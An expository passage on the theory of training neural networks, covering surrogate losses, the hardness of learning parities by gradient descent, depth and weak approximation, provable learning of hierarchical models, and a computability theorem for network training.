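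Labels can make learning hard even when the inputs are ordinary. Huang and Juba (2026) proved in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* that, for Gaussian inputs with arbitrary labels, coming close to the best half-space through the origin is hard. Their proof assumes that Learning With Errors, a problem about noisy linear equations that underlies much modern cryptography, is hard. The hard distribution in Zhao's example also comes from cryptography, in this case an encryption scheme. It resembles neither images nor text, so the example does not show that practical networks are unlearnable.

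### Replacing the count of errors

Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of training errors directly. A small enough change in the weights usually changes no predicted label, so the gradient of the error count is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore minimises a substitute loss that depends on the score. Let the true label y be 1 or −1, let s be the score with threshold 0, and let m = ys, which is positive when the predicted label is right. The table gives three common losses and the score that minimises the expected loss at an input whose true label is 1 with probability p.

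| Loss | Formula | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 if p > ½, −1 if p < ½ |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)) | log(p/(1 − p)) |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 2p − 1 |

All three scores are positive if p > ½ and negative if p < ½. So if the score can take any value at each input, minimising the expected loss gives the Bayes classifier.

Coming close to the minimum is also enough. For a score s between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss at an input is 1 − (2p − 1)s. If p > ½, the loss is smallest at s = 1, and any other score adds (2p − 1)(1 − s). A negative score gives the wrong label, so the excess error is 2p − 1, and the excess loss is larger because 1 − s > 1. The case p < ½ is symmetrical, so the excess error is never larger than the excess hinge loss. García and Petersen chose the hinge loss partly because it satisfies such an inequality, and they point out that for some substitute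 losses, the excess error may not fall fast even when the excess loss does.

The argument can fail when the network is too restricted to choose its score freely at each input. Suppose 80 per cent of inputs are at x = 1 with label 1, the rest are at x = 10 with label −1, and the score is wx with a single weight w. Any positive w mislabels 20 per cent of inputs. But the smallest expected hinge loss is 0.88, at w = −0.1, which mislabels 80 per cent. Raising w from there increases the loss from the inputs at x = 10 by more than it reduces the loss from the majority. Adding a bias fixes this, since the score 2 − x has zero hinge loss.

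Expressive power thus helps make the substitute loss reliable, but the loss can still be hard to minimise because the hinge loss, though convex in the score, is generally not convex in the weights of a network with hidden layers.

### Parity

Parity is the standard example of a classifier that is easy to represent but hard for gradient descent to find. Choose a subset I of d bits and give label 1 if an odd number of the bits in I are 1. XOR is the case of two bits. If I has k bits and s is their sum, the score

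ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − … ± 2·ReLU(s − k + 1)

is 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even. One hidden layer of at most d ReLUs, with weights no larger than 2 and biases below d, can therefore represent any of the 2^d parities.

To see what gradient descent can learn about I, we write the bits and labels as 1 and −1. The label is then the product χ_I(x) of the bits in I, up to a fixed sign. For uniformly random inputs, two different parities χ_I and χ_J are uncorrelated, because their product is itself a parity of at least one bit and so averages to 0.

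Suppose the network's score f starts between −1 and 1. The average hinge loss is then 1 minus the average of χ_I·f. The loss's derivative with respect to a weight is minus the average of χ_I·g, where g is the derivative of f with respect to that weight. The gradient therefore depends on the target χ_I only through its correlation with each g. Since the 2^d parities are mutually uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with g add up to at most the average of g², so a typical squared correlation is at most that average divided by 2^d.

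For d = 100, a typical derivative is about 10⁻¹⁵ of the size of g, so the weights barely move, and the same calculation applies at the next step. Gradients estimated from n examples also have a sampling error of about 1/√n, which exceeds the signal until n is comparable to 2^d, or about a billion examples for 30 bits. Some parities, particularly those of one or two bits, are exceptions because a few of the correlations with g can be large.

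Slightly more than d random examples are usually enough to determine I. With bits written as 0 and 1, each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 in d unknowns, one for each bit, that show whether the bit belongs to I. Gaussian elimination solves these equations in about d³ steps. The failure is specific to methods that use only averages over the examples.

Training on one example at a time is harder to analyse. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, cite a proof by Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon that this kind of training can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, given a suitable network. It could therefore imitate Gaussian elimination, but the proof is not evidence that ordinary networks would do so.

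### Learnability and weak approximation

Malach and colleagues showed that whether gradient descent succeeds in training a deep network can depend on what much shallower networks can approximate. The measure is again the average hinge loss, which is 1 when the score is always 0. A family of networks weakly approximates a sequence of targets if, for some polynomial q, its best loss on the kth target is at most 1 − 1/q(k), so a tiny advantage over that constant score is enough.

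Their first theorem fixes the input dimension and takes inputs uniform on the unit cube. Suppose ReLU networks with two hidden layers cannot weakly approximate the targets, even at a certain width that grows faster than every polynomial in k. Then polynomially many steps of gradient descent from a standard random start barely reduce the loss of a network with polynomially many parameters, whatever its depth. The reduction is less than 1/q(k) for every polynomial q, once k is large enough.

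The proof uses the same correlations as the parity example. Near a standard initialization, the derivative of the score with respect to each weight is a Lipschitz function of the input, so a network with two hidden layers can approximate it. If one of these derivatives correlated noticeably with the target, the shallow network approximating it would also weakly approximate the target, contrary to the assumption. The correlations are therefore all tiny, and the weights stay near their starting values.

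Telgarsky's alternating labels satisfy the assumption. The label switches between 1 and −1 on successive intervals of length 2^(−k) in the first coordinate. If g has Lipschitz constant L, its contributions from two neighbouring intervals nearly cancel, so its correlation with the label is at most L/2^(k+1). For k = 50, this is below 10⁻¹⁵·L. A deep network with few neurons can represent the labels, but gradient descent from a standard start does not find it. According to Malach and colleagues, rescaling the gradient to a fixed length would not help in practice, because a computer would round such small values to zero.

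The theorem has several restrictions:

- It assumes the exact gradient over the whole distribution, although Malach and colleagues describe an extension to gradients with added noise.
- Its conditions on the starting point require a differentiable activation function, which excludes the ReLU in the trained network.
- The width it allows the shallow network is exponential in the input dimension, so only extremely steep targets satisfy its assumption.

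The last restriction matters most for interpreting the theorem. Malach and colleagues attribute the failure to the target's large Lipschitz constant, so the theorem gives little information about smoother functions of many variables.

Within these limits, depth can help gradient descent only on targets that shallower networks already predict slightly better than a constant score does. Depth could still be useful, since a shallow network might be right 51 per cent of the time on a target that a deep one always gets right. Malach and colleagues think that one hidden layer can weakly approximate several of the functions used to separate networks with one hidden layer from those with two, including Safran and Shamir's. They leave open whether training deeper networks can learn these functions to arbitrary accuracy.

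However, weak approximation by shallow networks is not sufficient for learning. A network with one hidden layer can represent any parity perfectly, but gradient descent still fails on most parities. A second theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a different kind of algorithm, the statistical-query algorithm, which uses only averages over the distribution, each known up to a small error, and no individual examples. The condition involves kernel classes, which consist of weighted sums of fixed features with a bound on the weights. A statistical-query algorithm can efficiently score slightly above 0 on a whole class of targets if and only if a polynomial-size kernel class weakly approximates those targets.

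Parities fail this test as well. For a typical parity, the vector of its correlations with P features taking values between −1 and 1 has length at most about √(P/2^d). A weighted sum of the features whose weight vector has length q therefore has correlation at most about q·√(P/2^d) with the label, and its hinge loss is at least 1 minus this amount. The sum must use the same features for all 2^d parities, whereas a neural network can have different hidden neurons for each one. The theorem makes sense only for large classes of functions, because an algorithm that always returns one particular function "learns" it without any data.

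### Hierarchies that gradient descent can learn

For a long time, proofs that training succeeds mostly covered networks with two or three layers. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved such a result for networks whose depth can grow, trained only on pairs of inputs and labels.

Their inputs come from a simple grammar. The label is a symbol, which a random rule replaces with a string of s symbols. Random rules then replace each of these with s more symbols, and so on for L levels. The learner sees the label and the final string of d = s^L symbols, but not the levels in between. Every symbol has m possible replacements, and no string of s symbols can come from two different symbols, so the input determines the label.

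The network has L convolutional layers, each of which applies the same weights to every block of s symbols. Training starts with the layer nearest the input:

1. The layer learns to predict the label from the first block alone. The best prediction is the list of label probabilities given that block.
2. Two blocks with the same parent symbol give the same probabilities, because the label affects a block only through its parent. Under the theorem's assumptions, blocks with different parents give noticeably different probabilities.
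3. The layer's outputs therefore form one cluster for each parent symbol. Training has recovered the hidden symbols, up to their names, and the next layer can treat the clusters as its input symbols.

Differences between the probabilities shrink to about m^(−L/2) at the lowest level, so about m^L examples, up to smaller factors, are enough to distinguish them from sampling error. The required width and number of gradient steps are polynomial in m^L and the other parameters. If m = s, then m^L is the input length d. Parity has no such intermediate clues, because any set of bits that leaves out part of I carries no information about the label.

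Earlier experiments and heuristic arguments had suggested that shallow networks need about m^d examples. For s = 2, L = 5 and m = 4, the input has 32 symbols, m^L is 1,024 and m^d is about 2 × 10¹⁹. Ren and colleagues proved the deep-network half of this comparison, but the claim about shallow networks remains a conjecture.

The training method is also more controlled than usual. The designer must know s and match the network's layers to the levels of the grammar. Each layer applies fixed random features and trains only a linear map on them, which makes every stage a convex problem. Ren and colleagues verified that the required differences between probabilities exist for randomly drawn rules when m, s and the number of symbols grow like log d. Their theorem therefore shows that gradient descent can discover hidden intermediate features, but not that the standard method of training all the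 layers together does so on images or text.

Networks can learn much deeper hierarchies if the training data reveal the intermediate steps. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) considers examples that each have many labels. The simplest labels are thresholds of low-degree polynomials in the input, and every other label is a similarly simple function of simpler labels. A residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, learns all the labels from polynomially many examples when trained layer by layer. Training does not require knowing which labels are simple. The hierarchy can have polynomially many levels, whereas earlier results, according to Daniely, covered only functions that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute.

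This includes parity, if each example's labels also include the individual bits of I and the parities of its first two bits, its first three bits and so on. Each of these parities depends on two simpler labels, the previous parity and one more bit, so training can solve a sequence of easy problems instead of one with no usable gradient.

Daniely argues that people supply such labels in practice, for example by naming wheels and windows as well as cars, and that the internet contains vast numbers of them. This is a plausible explanation for why training succeeds, but the theorem requires every example to have all its labels, and Daniely notes that a real training image usually has only one, such as "dog" without "animal".

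### Outputs that no algorithm can compute

Bastounis and colleagues proved a computability result, Theorem 3.4, in addition to their instability theorem for networks of a fixed architecture. It applies to certain two-class labellings of the unit cube in at least two dimensions and to any fixed ReLU architecture with at least one hidden layer. If the hidden layers have widths N₁, N₂ and so on, the theorem requires at least 3(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)… training points.

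The task is to compute the outputs, on the training points, of a network whose training cost is within ε of the smallest possible. The cost function must ensure that every output is within η of its label, for some η < ½, whenever the cost is at most ε. For every algorithm, even a randomised one, and every probability p < ½, there are training sets on which the algorithm's answer is wrong by at least ¼ − ¾η with probability greater than p, although a suitable network exists for each of these sets.

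The theorem depends on how the algorithm reads its data. The algorithm cannot obtain a coordinate exactly, but it can request an approximation to within 2^(−j) for any j, any number of times, and it must work for every valid set of approximations. Bastounis and colleagues justify this model by noting that computers round numbers as simple as ⅓, and that rounding during a calculation often has the same effect as a slight change in the input.

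The proof reuses the alternating points from the instability theorem, with second coordinate δ for points labeled 1 and 0 for points labeled 0. If δ > 0, ReLU(x₂/δ) again fits every label. If δ = 0, all the points lie on a line, where the labels alternate too often for the architecture to fit, so every network is wrong by at least ½ at some point. An algorithm that stops after reading finitely many digits cannot distinguish δ = 0 from a sufficiently small positive δ. The best networks' outputs in the two cases differ by at least ½ − η at some point, so no single answer is close to both.

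In the theorem, the training sets on which an algorithm fails depend on the algorithm. Bastounis and colleagues summarise the result by saying that networks may provably exist although "no algorithm can compute them", which reads as if some good networks were out of reach of every algorithm. In the family used in the proof, an algorithm can read more and more digits until a second coordinate is clearly positive, estimate δ, and output a network that fits. It succeeds for every δ > 0, exactly when a perfect fit exists, but runs forever when δ = 0, so it cannot detect that no fit exists.

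An even simpler algorithm returns the given labels. Its output is within η of the best network's outputs whenever δ > 0. It fails at δ = 0 only because the architecture cannot produce those labels, and that failure would matter little to someone who wants correct labels.

The theorem also depends on the strict cost function. With mean squared error on r points, ε must be below 1/(4r), because otherwise a single output could be wrong by ½. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons requires at least 30,603 points, so ε must be below about 8 × 10⁻⁶. The theorem does not apply to a training procedure that accepts a few wrong labels. The proof also does not work for a network large enough to fit the points on the line, since the labels are then attainable for δ = 0 as well.

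Finally, an algorithm can read stored data exactly. In an 8-bit image, δ is either 0 or at least 1/255, and the algorithm can tell which by reading the file. Given such data, the exact algorithm that Froese and Hertrich cite finds the best network with one hidden layer under a convex loss, although it may take too long to be practical.
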